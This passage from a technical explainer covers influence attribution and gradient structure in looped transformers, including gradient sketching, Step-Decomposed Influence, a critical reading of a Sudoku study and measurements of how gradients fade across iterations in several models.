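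Such checks are worth running because Merin had to discard an earlier study after discovering, only once it was scored, that its truncated gradient was 87% wrong. The study used mixed precision, in which PyTorch does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit copies of the weights. The early iterations ran first, without gradient tracking, and PyTorch kept the copies it had made for them. The later iterations reused those copies, which had no link back to the real weights, so the shared weights received almost no gradient. Later runs compared the truncated gradient in the training precision with a full-precision version before training began.

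Even adding up the results can introduce errors. When Merin used 32-bit sums over about 140 million weights, the cosines measuring how closely two gradients align came out 0.004 to 0.007 too high. One came out as 1.017, although a cosine can't exceed 1. Merin recomputed the affected results with 64-bit sums.

### Compressing gradients with CountSketch

Some analyses, such as influence scores, require only inner products between gradients, not the individual entries of φ_t. These analyses can use a sketch instead of φ_t. A sketch is a much shorter vector that approximately preserves the inner products.

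Kaissis and colleagues use two kinds of sketch. One is CountSketch, which was introduced in 2002 to find frequent items in data streams. It takes a single vector, assigns each entry at random to one of m buckets, and gives each entry a random sign. The sketch is the list of signed sums, one for each bucket.

Take x = (2, 1, 0, 3) and y = (1, 2, 1, 1), whose inner product is 7. Suppose that m = 2, and that entries 1 and 3 go into the first bucket and entries 2 and 4 into the second. The result then depends on the signs:

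| Signs of entries 1 to 4 | Sketch of x | Sketch of y | Inner product of sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, + | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | 16 |
| +, +, +, − | (2, −2) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| +, +, −, + | (2, 4) | (0, 3) | 12 |
| +, +, −, − | (2, −2) | (0, 1) | −2 |

None of the four estimates is close to 7, but their average is exactly 7. Products of matching entries are always added, because both entries are multiplied by the same sign. Products of different entries in the same bucket are added half the time and subtracted half the time, so they cancel on average, however the entries are assigned to buckets. With more buckets, fewer entries collide and a single estimate becomes more reliable. Both vectors have to use the same buckets and signs, or the sketches can't be compared.

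### TensorSketch for weight matrices

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, and the per-iteration term for a weight matrix is a sum of outer products δ ⊗ a, one for each token. TensorSketch compresses each outer product directly from its two vectors, whereas CountSketch would require computing the matrix's full gradient first. Earlier influence tools also built the full gradient for each example before compressing it, so their peak memory use stayed high.

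It does so by choosing the buckets in a structured way. Each entry of δ and each entry of a gets a random bucket and sign, as in CountSketch. The entry in row p and column q of the outer product goes into the bucket whose number is the sum of the bucket numbers for p and q, wrapping around after the last bucket. Its sign is the product of the signs assigned to p and q.

For example, take δ = (−1, 2) and a = (2, 1), with three buckets numbered 0 to 2. Let the entries of δ go into buckets 0 and 1 with signs + and −, and the entries of a into buckets 1 and 2, both with sign +. The two short sketches are (−1, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Pham and Pagh (2025), in *Tensor Sketch*, explain the next step by treating each sketch as a polynomial, with the bucket number as the power of a variable z. Multiplying the polynomials gives

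(−1 − 2z)(2z + z²) = −2z − 5z² − 2z³.

With three buckets, z³ wraps around to bucket 0, so the sketch of the outer product is (−2, −2, −5). Building the outer product, whose rows are (−2, −1) and (4, 2), and assigning its four entries to buckets one at a time gives the same sketch.

The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of waves, makes this multiplication quick. The computer transforms both sketches, multiplies them entry by entry, and transforms the result back. The number of operations grows with the lengths of the two vectors plus m log m. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns and m = 2,048, this is roughly 28,000 operations, up to a constant factor, while writing out the outer product takes 4 million multiplications for every token.

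### Why the sketches add up

Both kinds of sketch are linear, so the sketch of a sum equals the sum of the sketches if the buckets and signs stay the same. Suppose the text has another token with δ = (1, 0) and a = (2, 3). Its outer product has the sketch (0, 2, 3). Adding this to the sketch above gives (−2, 0, −2), which is the sketch of the sum of the two outer products.

Kaissis and colleagues use this property during the backward pass. Hooks save the vectors a that enter each layer in the forward pass and read the gradients δ in the backward pass. For each iteration and each weight matrix, the code sketches the outer product for every token and adds up the sketches. It sketches biases and other weight vectors with CountSketch. This produces a sketch of φ_t without ever building φ_t itself.

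Adding the sketches of φ_1 to φ_τ gives the sketch of the full gradient, so the per-iteration scores add up to the total score, as the exact scores do. In their test, the sum and the total agreed to within about 0.0000001. This confirms that the code handles the iterations consistently, but the agreement would be just as close if m were so small that every score was badly wrong.

A sketch can't be turned back into a gradient, so it can't be used to find, for instance, which weight in a layer contributed most at iteration 5. Finding that weight requires one of the exact methods.

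### How accurate the sketches are

To measure the error, Kaissis and colleagues built a looped GPT-style model with 135.1 million parameters, layers arranged like Huginn's, and a shared block that runs 32 times. They computed the scores from complete gradients and again from sketches, with ten random choices of buckets and signs. They used random tokens as input because they were testing only accuracy and resource use.

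With sketches of length m = 2,048, the relative error was about 3.9% for the per-iteration scores and 2.2% for the totals. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it requires a sketch about four times as long. Each of the 48 sets of weights in the block has its own sketch, for a total of about 98,000 numbers per iteration. By their estimate, this takes about a thousandth of the memory needed for the complete terms.

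On a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, the largest feasible batch rose from 4 texts to 40. Computing the scores for 40 texts took about 2.6 seconds longer per saved model than running the forward pass alone.

They also prove a limit on the error. The sketched inner product is correct on average, and for a training gradient g and a per-iteration term φ_t its variance is at most

(6/m + 4/m²) · |g|² · |φ_t|²,

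where |g| and |φ_t| are the lengths of the two vectors. The earlier bound by Pham and Pagh had 8/m in place of the bracket. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model doesn't necessarily need a longer sketch. For m = 2,048, the typical error is at most about 5.4% of the product of the two lengths. Kaissis and colleagues show that some gradients come arbitrarily close to this limit. The error should usually be smaller when the gradient is spread over many sets of weights, because their sketches are independent and the errors partly average out.

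However, the bound is relative to the product of the gradients' lengths, not to the score. If two long gradients are almost at right angles, their inner product might be only 1% of that product, and an error of 5% would be five times the score. The measured 3.9% doesn't rule this out, because it is calculated over the whole table of scores and the largest scores dominate it. The test also used the same texts on both sides, so the table includes each text's score with itself, and those scores are likely to be among the largest. Compression should therefore preserve a strong influence at one iteration, but measuring a weak one may require a longer sketch or an exact calculation.

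## Which training examples affect which iteration?

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, an influence score built from the inner products that sketches preserve. TracIn adds up the changes in the loss on a test example each time the model trains on one chosen example. Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI) splits a looped model's TracIn score into one score for each iteration.

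### TracIn

Suppose the model takes one step of plain gradient descent on a training example z. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on z, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The step changes the weights by −η g(z). If the step is small, the loss on a test example z′ changes by about

−η g(z)·g(z′),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the dot product is positive, training on z lowers the loss on z′, and when it is negative, training on z raises it.

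The ideal version of TracIn adds up η g(z)·g(z′) over every step that used z. It assumes that each step uses a single example and that the optimiser is plain gradient descent, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls both assumptions unrealistic. The practical version uses K saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = η_1 g_1(z)·g_1(z′) + … + η_K g_K(z)·g_K(z′),

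where g_k is the gradient at checkpoint k and η_k is the learning rate at that point. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), this version assumes that the model trains on every example once between checkpoints. The gradient at the checkpoint then stands in for the gradient at the step itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

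Garima and colleagues also reduce the computation by using only some of the layers. For a looped model, Kaissis and colleagues use only the weights of the shared block, so their total leaves out any effect that training example z had on the read-in and read-out layers.

### From one score to τ scores

The test example's gradient for the shared block is the sum of its per-iteration terms, φ_1(z′) + … + φ_τ(z′). SDI replaces the whole gradient with one of these terms:

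I_t(z, z′) = η_1 g_1(z)·φ_{t,1}(z′) + … + η_K g_K(z)·φ_{t,K}(z′),

where φ_{t,k}(z′) is the term for iteration t at checkpoint k. The SDI of z on z′ is the list I_1 to I_τ. Because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, the τ scores add up exactly to TracIn for the shared block.

The SDI score for iteration t is η g(z)·φ_t(z′). This is approximately how much one gradient descent step on z would lower the loss on the test example z′ if, when processing z′, only iteration t used the updated weights and the other iterations kept the old ones.

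In the running example, h_t = w·h_{t−1} + 1 with loss h_3, opposite scores can cancel to give a total of zero. The test example is the case w = −0.5, where the terms are 0, −0.5 and 0.5. The training example starts from h_0 = 4 instead of 0, as it would if the read-in layers gave it a different first state. Its later states are −1, 1.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each iteration's incoming state (4, −1 and 1.5) by its backward signal (0.25, −0.5 and 1) gives the terms 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the training example's gradient is 3.

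With one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.01, the SDI scores are

0.01 × 3 × (0, −0.5, 0.5) = (0, −0.015, 0.015),

and TracIn is 0. We can check these scores by taking the training step, which lowers w from −0.5 to −0.53. If only the second iteration of the test example used the new weight, the loss would rise from 0.75 to 0.765. If only the third iteration used it, the loss would fall to 0.735. When both use it, the loss is 0.7509, almost the same as before.

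TracIn therefore correctly estimates that training on z hardly changes the test loss. SDI shows why, but it doesn't reveal any further effect on the output.

Scores can also cancel across checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* finds that the influence of one example on another can change sign during training, with sharp peaks when the model enters a new stage of learning. SDI still sums over checkpoints, so an example that helps at iteration 5 early in training and hurts there later can get a score near zero for that iteration. Keeping the checkpoints separate would avoid this but produce K times as many scores.

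### Test iterations and training iterations

SDI splits the computation on the test example and keeps the training example's gradient whole. Kaissis and colleagues also define the reverse, which splits the training example's gradient into φ_1(z) to φ_τ(z) and keeps the test example's gradient whole. The reverse scores show which iterations of the training computation produced the useful part of the weight change.

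A matrix combines the two. Its entry for training iteration s and test iteration t is η φ_s(z)·φ_t(z′), added up over the checkpoints. In the running example, the matrix is:

| | Test iteration 1 | Test iteration 2 | Test iteration 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training iteration 1 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Training iteration 2 | 0 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Training iteration 3 | 0 | −0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0 |
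| Sum | 0 | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |

The bottom row contains the SDI scores. The last column contains the training-side scores, which are all zero because the test example's whole gradient is zero. A researcher who used only the training-side split would miss the cancellation.

The matrix also separates out the effect of sharing weights. If each iteration had its own weights, the gradient from training iteration 2 would change only the weights used at iteration 2, so only the diagonal entries would count. They add up to 0.005, a small improvement. The off-diagonal entries exist because whatever the block learns at one iteration applies at all the others. They add up to −0.005, which cancels the improvement.

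A similar question arises for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, using the same network at every step. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cites an observation by Serrà and colleagues that attribution can improve dramatically when the training and test gradients come from the same denoising step. In the matrix above, that would mean using the diagonal. The comparison is limited because diffusion training normally picks one noise level at random and computes a loss for that level alone, so each denoising step has its own gradient without any unrolling. A looped transformer with a single loss at the end must backpropagate that loss to each iteration. Matching is also less clear in a looped model when the number of iterations varies, since iteration 8 can be the last of 8 or an early one of 32.

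Kaissis and colleagues' experiments use the test-side split. Their software, described on PyPI's *Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI)* page, returns a score for each combination of training example, test example and test iteration, and can also return the matrix. It finds the number of iterations by counting how many times one pass uses the selected weights, so the user has to select only the shared block.

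With 512 training examples, 512 test examples and 32 iterations, the table of scores has about 8.4 million entries. For large training sets, Kaissis and colleagues suggest searching for the training examples whose sketched gradients best match the test example's, then computing SDI only for those. But a search based on whole gradients would miss the examples whose scores cancel across iterations. Searching separately with each φ_t(z′) would find them, but would take τ searches for each test example.

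### The Sudoku study

Kaissis and colleagues also applied SDI to a parity task and a small chat model, but their Sudoku study compares training examples in the most detail. It uses 10,000 puzzles and measures difficulty by the number of blank cells. The model trains on the easiest 80% and is tested on the hardest 20%, which have 46 to 50 blanks, more than most of the training puzzles have.

The model is a small looped transformer whose shared block is a single layer. It has no input injection, and each cell of the grid can use information from every other cell. In training, each batch used a random number of iterations between 1 and 64, with an average of 32. Testing used fixed numbers of iterations from 4 to 64. A puzzle counted as solved only if every blank was filled correctly.

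Accuracy depended more on the number of iterations for harder puzzles. Their accuracy fell sharply with fewer iterations and rose with more until it levelled off. The February 2026 preprint puts this plateau at about 64 iterations in the main text but at about 32 in the figure caption, which explains that larger values are included to show the plateau. The caption's figure is more plausible, because 64 was the largest number tested and a plateau starting there would not be visible. Kaissis and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and their summary on the conference's site says only that harder problems benefit from more computation.

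#### SDI energy

For the influence scores, Kaissis and colleagues sampled 512 training puzzles and 512 test puzzles and ran each for 32 iterations. They define the SDI energy of a test puzzle at iteration t as the sum of |I_t| over the sampled training puzzles. Taking absolute values stops helpful and harmful influence from cancelling, but it also hides whether the training puzzles helped.

Energy fell over the iterations, but more slowly for harder test puzzles. The paper takes this as a sign that later iterations stay relevant for the puzzles that gain most from extra computation.

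The late share, the fraction of a test puzzle's energy in iterations 17 to 32, gives a better idea of the size of this effect. It would be 50% if energy were spread evenly. For energy from easy training puzzles, the late share was 24.0% for test puzzles with 46 or 47 blanks and 24.3% for those with 49 or 50. For energy from hard training puzzles, it was 24.9% and 25.3%. About three quarters of the energy was in the first half of the loop in every case, and the difficulty of the test puzzle changed the late share by less than half a percentage point.

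The difference between the energy curves therefore probably reflects the total amount of energy more than its timing. It may also come from the last few iterations, where the plot's logarithmic scale makes the small amounts of energy easy to see. The test puzzles also covered a narrow range of difficulty, so including puzzles with 30 blanks might show a larger contrast. The scores cover only the first 32 iterations, so they can't show whether influence continues between iterations 33 and 64.

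#### Easy and hard training puzzles

The study counts training puzzles with at most 42 blanks as easy and those with at least 45 as hard:

| Measure | Easy training puzzles | Hard training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median self-influence | 0.225 | 0.451 |
| Median cross-influence mass | 3.07 | 4.43 |
| Share of influence on test puzzles with 46–47 blanks | 28.9% | 37.7% |
| Share of influence on test puzzles with 49–50 blanks | 27.9% | 38.9% |
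| Late share, test puzzles with 46–47 blanks | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| Late share, test puzzles with 49–50 blanks | 24.3% | 25.3% |

Self-influence is the TracIn score of a puzzle on itself. Cross-influence mass is the sum of a training puzzle's absolute TracIn scores over all the sampled test puzzles. Kaissis and colleagues use self-influence as a stand-in for memorisation and conclude that the model memorises hard puzzles more. They find this notable because all Sudoku puzzles follow the same rules on the same grid. Rarity therefore doesn't explain the memorisation here, although it could in ordinary text, where hard examples are often rare.

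Hard puzzles have much higher self-influence than easy ones, although the groups overlap. The middle half of the easy puzzles ranged from 0.155 to 0.367, and the middle half of the hard ones from 0.303 to 0.787. Across all the sampled training puzzles, self-influence and the number of blanks had a Spearman correlation of 0.428, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical. This correlation is moderate, so many puzzles with few blanks have higher self-influence than some puzzles with more.

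It is less clear that self-influence measures memorisation. At each checkpoint it equals the learning rate times the squared length of the puzzle's gradient, so it is high for any puzzle that the model still gets badly wrong. The loss is averaged over the blanks, so hard puzzles don't get longer gradients just because they have more blanks. But they would also have long gradients if the model did poorly on them and hadn't memorised them. A direct test would train the model with and without a puzzle and compare its accuracy on that puzzle.

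Gradient length may also explain the study's most striking correlation. Training puzzles with high self-influence also tended to have high cross-influence mass (Spearman correlation 0.919). No puzzle in the bottom quarter for self-influence was in the top quarter for cross-influence. Kaissis and colleagues conclude that the puzzles with the broadest influence are also the most memorised.

A longer gradient raises both a puzzle's self-influence and its cross-influence mass. If the gradient became 1.42 times as long without changing direction, self-influence would double and cross-influence mass would rise by a factor of 1.42. The median self-influence of hard puzzles is 2.00 times that of easy ones, and their median cross-influence mass is 1.44 times as high, which is almost exactly what we would expect if hard puzzles had longer gradients that were no better aligned with the test puzzles.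 This check is rough because both measures sum over several checkpoints, but it suggests that the correlation of 0.919 largely follows from how the two measures are defined.

This problem is familiar in data attribution. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* notes that some outlier examples have very large gradients, which leads to overestimates of their influence. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* describes the common remedy of scaling all gradients to the same length before comparing them. Repeating the Sudoku study with scaled gradients would show whether hard puzzles still stand out.

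#### The timing of influence

Hard training puzzles had a late share 0.9 or 1.0 percentage points higher than easy ones. Chance variation between test puzzles is unlikely to explain these differences (p < 0.001 in each test), but a study with hundreds of paired measurements can detect very small differences. These are too small to support Kaissis and colleagues' reading that hard puzzles exert their influence for longer in the loop. The differences are also weak support for their link to an earlier finding that, in other kinds of neural network, harder examples are first classified correctly in deeper layers.

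The groups look so similar partly because SDI compares easy and hard training puzzles with the same 32 vectors, the test puzzle's terms φ_1 to φ_32. At a single checkpoint, doubling the length of every gradient in a group would double the group's energy at every iteration and leave its late share unchanged. The shares can differ only if the groups' gradients point in different directions or are weighted toward different puzzles or checkpoints. The training-side split might be more informative because it would show whether hard puzzles produce their own gradients at later iterations.

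Hard training puzzles also had a slightly larger share of the influence on the hardest test puzzles (38.9%) than on the easier ones (37.7%). Kaissis and colleagues take this to mean that hard training puzzles help more with harder test puzzles. But the shares are calculated from absolute values, so they count harmful influence as well.

The number of iterations varied between batches during training, but every gradient in the analysis came from a run of 32 iterations. If a batch ran for 12 iterations in training, for example, its actual weight update came from a different gradient from the one analysed. Kaissis and colleagues acknowledge that iteration numbers aren't always comparable across examples when the number of iterations varies.

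### Adam and other optimisers

Developers train most large models with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients can therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), TracIn is exact for plain gradient descent but does not account for this rescaling.

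A score can even have the wrong sign. For example, a model with two weights might have a gradient of (1, 0.1) on a training example and (0.1, −0.5) on a test example. The dot product is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so TracIn predicts that training on the first example lowers the test loss. But Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the training loss. The relevant dot product is then (1, 1)·(0.1, −0.5) = −0.4, so the test loss rises.

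Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They trained models with AdamW, then repeated the training with one example left out of a single update and recorded how the final loss changed. They compared these changes with two estimates, one that assumes plain gradient descent and one that follows AdamW's actual updates. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text at a learning rate of 0.0001, the Spearman correlation with the true changes was 0.372 for the gradient descent estimate and 0.734 for the AdamW estimate. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, at the lowest learning rate tested, the correlations were 0.330 and 0.665.

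Both estimates differ from TracIn because they also model how later updates carry the change forward. The results show how much accuracy an estimate can lose by assuming the wrong optimiser, but they don't measure how accurate SDI is. Even the better estimate, which accounts for AdamW, reached only 0.276 at the highest learning rate tested on the Llama model. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to treating each update as a small, linear change. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of later updates.

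Kaissis and colleagues accept that when training uses momentum or adaptive scaling, SDI measures gradient similarity along the training run rather than approximating the optimiser's updates. They suggest including the optimiser's scaling in the dot product.

The score could still be split over iterations with Adam. If u(z) is the weight change that Adam makes because of training example z, the score for iteration t becomes −u(z)·φ_t(z′). These scores add up to the total because only the test example's gradient is split. However, u(z) is hard to find because Adam's scaling depends on every example in the batch and on earlier batches.

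Several methods already approximate it. *OptiSelect* describes LESS, a data-selection method that extends TracIn to account for Adam's average of squared gradients. For models trained with Adam, data chosen by LESS gave better results than data chosen by assuming plain gradient descent. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) comes closer to what SDI requires. It splits a gradient into components, measures the influence of each with a dot product, and uses two small adjustments to make Adam's update separable into the same components. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives influence scores for models trained with AdamW, including scores for single steps, but these are training steps, not iterations of a block.

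### Removing an example

People often want to use influence scores to answer practical questions, such as what would happen if they removed a training example. Kaissis and colleagues state that SDI can't guarantee an answer, because it measures only how well gradients align. It also can't separate examples that share features. If a thousand puzzles require the same technique, each may get a high score, although removing any one of them would change very little.

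TracIn itself predicts the effects of retraining only modestly well. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) compares several methods by their linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the relative performance of models retrained on different random subsets of the data, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. TracIn scored 0.187 for a model trained with plain gradient descent and 0.172 with Adam. The paper's own method scored highest, at 0.271 and 0.264. Influence functions with a common curvature approximation scored only 0.042 and 0.051, so TracIn's low scores are not unusual.

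A stronger test would add or remove influential training samples and measure the effect, as Chen, Luo and Pan did for ordinary transformers in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They used influence scores to find the training samples behind particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between positions. Removing a small fraction of the high-influence samples, or adding more of them, changed how those heads emerged in training, while doing the same with random samples had no effect.

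The same experiment on a looped model could test the total but not its split across iterations, because retraining without an example changes the shared weights and therefore every iteration at once. I_t describes what happens when only iteration t receives the new weights, which retraining never produces. Researchers could test I_t by loading the updated weights at iteration t, keeping the old weights at the others, and measuring the loss, as in the numerical example above. This needs only forward passes once both sets of weights exist. They could repeat this for every iteration of the Sudoku model and compare the results with the SDI scores. If the two agreed, the scores would correctly describe single-iteration changes, though still not what the whole network would do without the example.

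### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Influence functions are the main alternative to TracIn. They estimate how the fully trained weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more, which depends on the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian H describes this curvature. It is the table of second derivatives, which record how the gradient for each weight changes as every other weight changes. With the sign chosen so that positive scores mean a lower test loss, the influence of z on z′ is proportional to

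g(z′)·H⁻¹g(z),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.

Kaissis and colleagues give two reasons for using TracIn instead of influence functions. First, influence functions usually assume that training has converged, whereas TracIn works at any checkpoint. Second, in their view, it is unclear how to split a score that contains H⁻¹ into equally interpretable scores for each iteration.

The test side can be split the same way. Replacing g(z′) with φ_t(z′) gives τ scores that add up to the whole, and each one estimates how the weight shift caused by z would affect the loss through iteration t. *dattri-LLM* (2026) similarly splits the influence scores of Pythia-410M, an ordinary transformer, over the tokens of the training text, using two standard approximations of the curvature, K-FAC and EK-FAC. The token scores add up exactly to the score for the whole text. This appears to be the closest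 later work to a curvature-based SDI, but it doesn't split anything by iteration.

The training side is harder to interpret. H⁻¹ turns the gradient from one training iteration into a weight shift that depends on the curvature at all the iterations, so a score for training iteration s would also reflect the other iterations.

Computing the curvature is also a problem, because a shared weight at one iteration interacts with the same weight at another. In the running example with separate copies, the loss is 1 + w₃ + w₃w₂. Its second derivatives with respect to w₂ alone and w₃ alone are both 0. The mixed derivative, which measures how the effect of one copy depends on the other, is 1. It counts twice, once for each order of differentiation, so the second derivative of the shared-weight loss, 1 + w + w², is 2. All the curvature therefore comes from interactions between iterations, and an approximation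 that kept only each iteration's own curvature would give 0, which has no inverse.

Practical approximations drop terms of this kind. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) shows that when a layer uses the same weights at every token position, the exact Hessian has a term for each pair of positions. The usual simplification keeps only the terms that pair a position with itself and averages their curvature. According to the paper, this should be more accurate when the loss doesn't couple the tokens. In a looped block the iterations are always coupled, because each one receives the previous one's output. Applying K-FAC to a shared block as if its iterations were independent samples could therefore miss much of the curvature, even though the resulting scores would still add up correctly. Computing the exact Hessian of a small looped model would show how large the error is.

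## How is the gradient spread over early and late iterations?

In the Sudoku model, about three quarters of the influence came from the first half of the loop. In several looped language models, most of the gradient comes from the last few iterations. The difference depends largely on whether each iteration shrinks or amplifies a small change to the hidden state.

### Why the terms fade

The backward signal reaches an early iteration only after passing back through every later one. If each iteration multiplies the signal's size by a factor ρ, the signal j iterations before the end is ρ^j times as large as at the end. Ten iterations back, it is 11% of its size at the end if ρ = 0.8, and 0.1% if ρ = 0.5.

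The per-iteration terms fade at the same rate as the backward signal only if the immediate derivative stays about the same size. In Pascanu and colleagues' linear case, its size changes, which is why all the terms there are equal. But once the hidden state stops changing, the immediate derivative does too, and the backward signal alone determines how the terms fade.

The running example, h_t = w·h_{t−1} + 1 with h_0 = 0, behaves this way at w = 0.5. The states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and they approach 2. This is a fixed point, a state that the block leaves unchanged, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. After many iterations, the last iteration's term in the gradient is close to 2, the one before it is close to 1, and the terms keep roughly halving going further back. They add up to about 4.

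### Fixed points and the Neumann series

When the hidden state is a vector at a fixed point, every late iteration has the same Jacobian J and the same immediate derivative, written here as P. The full gradient for a long run is then

λ_τ P + λ_τ J P + λ_τ J² P + … = λ_τ (I + J + J² + …) P,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum in brackets is called a Neumann series. It is the matrix version of 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), and it adds up to (I − J)⁻¹ if repeated multiplication by J shrinks every vector to zero. In the example, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and multiplying by the last term, 2, gives 4. We can check this directly, because the fixed point is 1/(1 − w) and its derivative at w = 0.5 is also 4.

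The formula gives the gradient without unrolling the iterations. Equilibrium models, a type of implicit model, define their output as the fixed point of a block, so training needs only the block's behaviour at that point. Working with the inverse matrix takes a lot of computation, so developers often keep only the first term of the series, I. This one-step gradient matches truncated backpropagation with k = 1. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same connection for looped transformers, where truncating backpropagation to the last k iterations amounts to keeping k terms of the series.

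In the example, keeping only the last k terms loses exactly 0.5^k of the gradient, which is 50% at k = 1 and about 6% at k = 4. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that the error also decays exponentially for vectors if J shortens every vector it multiplies.

Real models can violate this condition and still have a fading signal. Merin found that one iteration of Huginn can stretch some directions about 14 times, and one iteration of the 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae about 30 times, although the backward signal shrinks in both. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) shows how this can happen. It stretches the vector (0, 1) about tenfold on the first multiplication, but after ten multiplications the vector has about a fifth of its original length.

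At a fixed point, an iteration's term in the gradient depends on how many iterations follow it, not on its position from the start. Iteration 14 of 16 and iteration 30 of 32 have the same term if the state settled well before both.

### Do the states of language models settle?

Huginn's states tend towards fixed points, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026). The paper counts a token as converged once its hidden state changes by less than 2% per iteration and stays below that level. Tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of iterations, and later tokens sometimes converge before earlier ones. Each per-iteration term sums over tokens, so it can mix tokens that have settled with tokens that are still changing.

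*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that each layer in a block often settles at its own fixed point, so the hidden state repeats the same cycle in every iteration. Measuring whether a layer has settled therefore requires comparing its state across iterations.

Whether a model counts as settled also depends on the measure. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines a model trained with exactly two iterations and then run for more. The direction of its hidden state settles, but the state still changes by 12% to 20% per iteration because its length keeps changing, so the model would never count as settled under a 2% threshold. Its loss also gets worse as the direction settles, so a stable direction doesn't guarantee a stable output. The paper finds that settling becomes a usable sign of a stable output when training varies the number of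 iterations.

### The lost gradient in nine models

Merin measured how the gradient fades in seven published looped language models and two conversions of SmolLM2, a small ordinary transformer. The lost gradient at k is the size of the part of the gradient that truncation to the last k iterations would drop, divided by the size of the full gradient. Merin took its median over 16 or 32 held-out texts per model. To estimate ρ, Merin fitted a line to the logarithm of the backward signal's size over all the iterations.

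| Model | Iterations | ρ | Lost gradient, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Parcae, 1.3 billion parameters | 16 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Parcae, 370 million | 16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Parcae, 140 million | 16 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| SmolLM2, conversion A | 8 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| SmolLM2, conversion B | 8 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.021 |
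| Part II model, varied iterations in training | 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Part II model, always 5 iterations | 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 4 | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 | – |

The two Part II models are small models from *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*. For Huginn and the largest Parcae, the figures cover only the injection layer and the first layer of the shared block. On two smaller models, figures from those layers alone were within 0.025 of figures from all the weights.

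The gradient fades so quickly in the SmolLM2 conversions that the last four iterations contain nearly all of it. It fades much more slowly in Huginn. Huginn's training covers the last 8 iterations, and at 32 iterations the lost gradient for this window is still 0.36.

If the terms fade geometrically and point in broadly similar directions, the lost gradient should be close to ρ^k. For Huginn at k = 4, this rule gives 0.59, and the measured value is 0.62. The rule was within about 20% of the measurements at the iteration counts in the table for the six models with a fading signal and more than five iterations.

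#### More iterations hardly change the result

Doubling the iterations from 32 to 64 changed the lost gradient by at most 0.013 on the two smaller Parcae models, for k up to 8. On Huginn it changed by up to 0.030. On the smallest Parcae model, the values stayed the same up to 128 iterations. We would expect this if the state has settled, because the last k iterations then work on the same states regardless of how many came before.

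The fitted ρ is less stable. On the 370-million-parameter Parcae, it rose from 0.81 at 16 iterations to 0.91 at 64. The backward signal fades quickly near the output and more slowly further back, so a longer run adds more of the slow part to the fit. The terms in that part are small and barely affect the lost gradient, but they raise ρ. At 64 iterations, ρ^4 was 1.46 times the measured lost gradient on this model. Unlike a value of ρ, a lost-gradient curve from a short run can therefore be applied to a longer one.

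#### Ouro's growing signal

In Ouro, the backward signal grows about fourfold as it passes back through the last iteration, and by a further factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at each earlier one. Dropping only the first of the four iterations gives a lost gradient of 0.71. Ouro's training loss, which combines the outputs of all four iterations, gives slightly higher values, though Merin left out the entropy term from this loss.

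Ouro rescales its hidden state between iterations, so Merin checked whether the growth merely reflects changes in the state's size. After adjusting for size, the signal still grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 per iteration.

The cause is uncertain. Ouro apparently trains through all its iterations, but so does one of the Part II models, whose signal fades. Ouro's lack of input injection is a more likely factor. Without injection, a block that shrank every difference between hidden states would erase the prompt. This would explain why the signal doesn't fade quickly, but not why it grows so much. The Sudoku model also lacks input injection, and its influence is also concentrated early in the loop. Two models are too few to establish the link, especially as they differ in many other ways.

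### Why the lost gradient isn't a share

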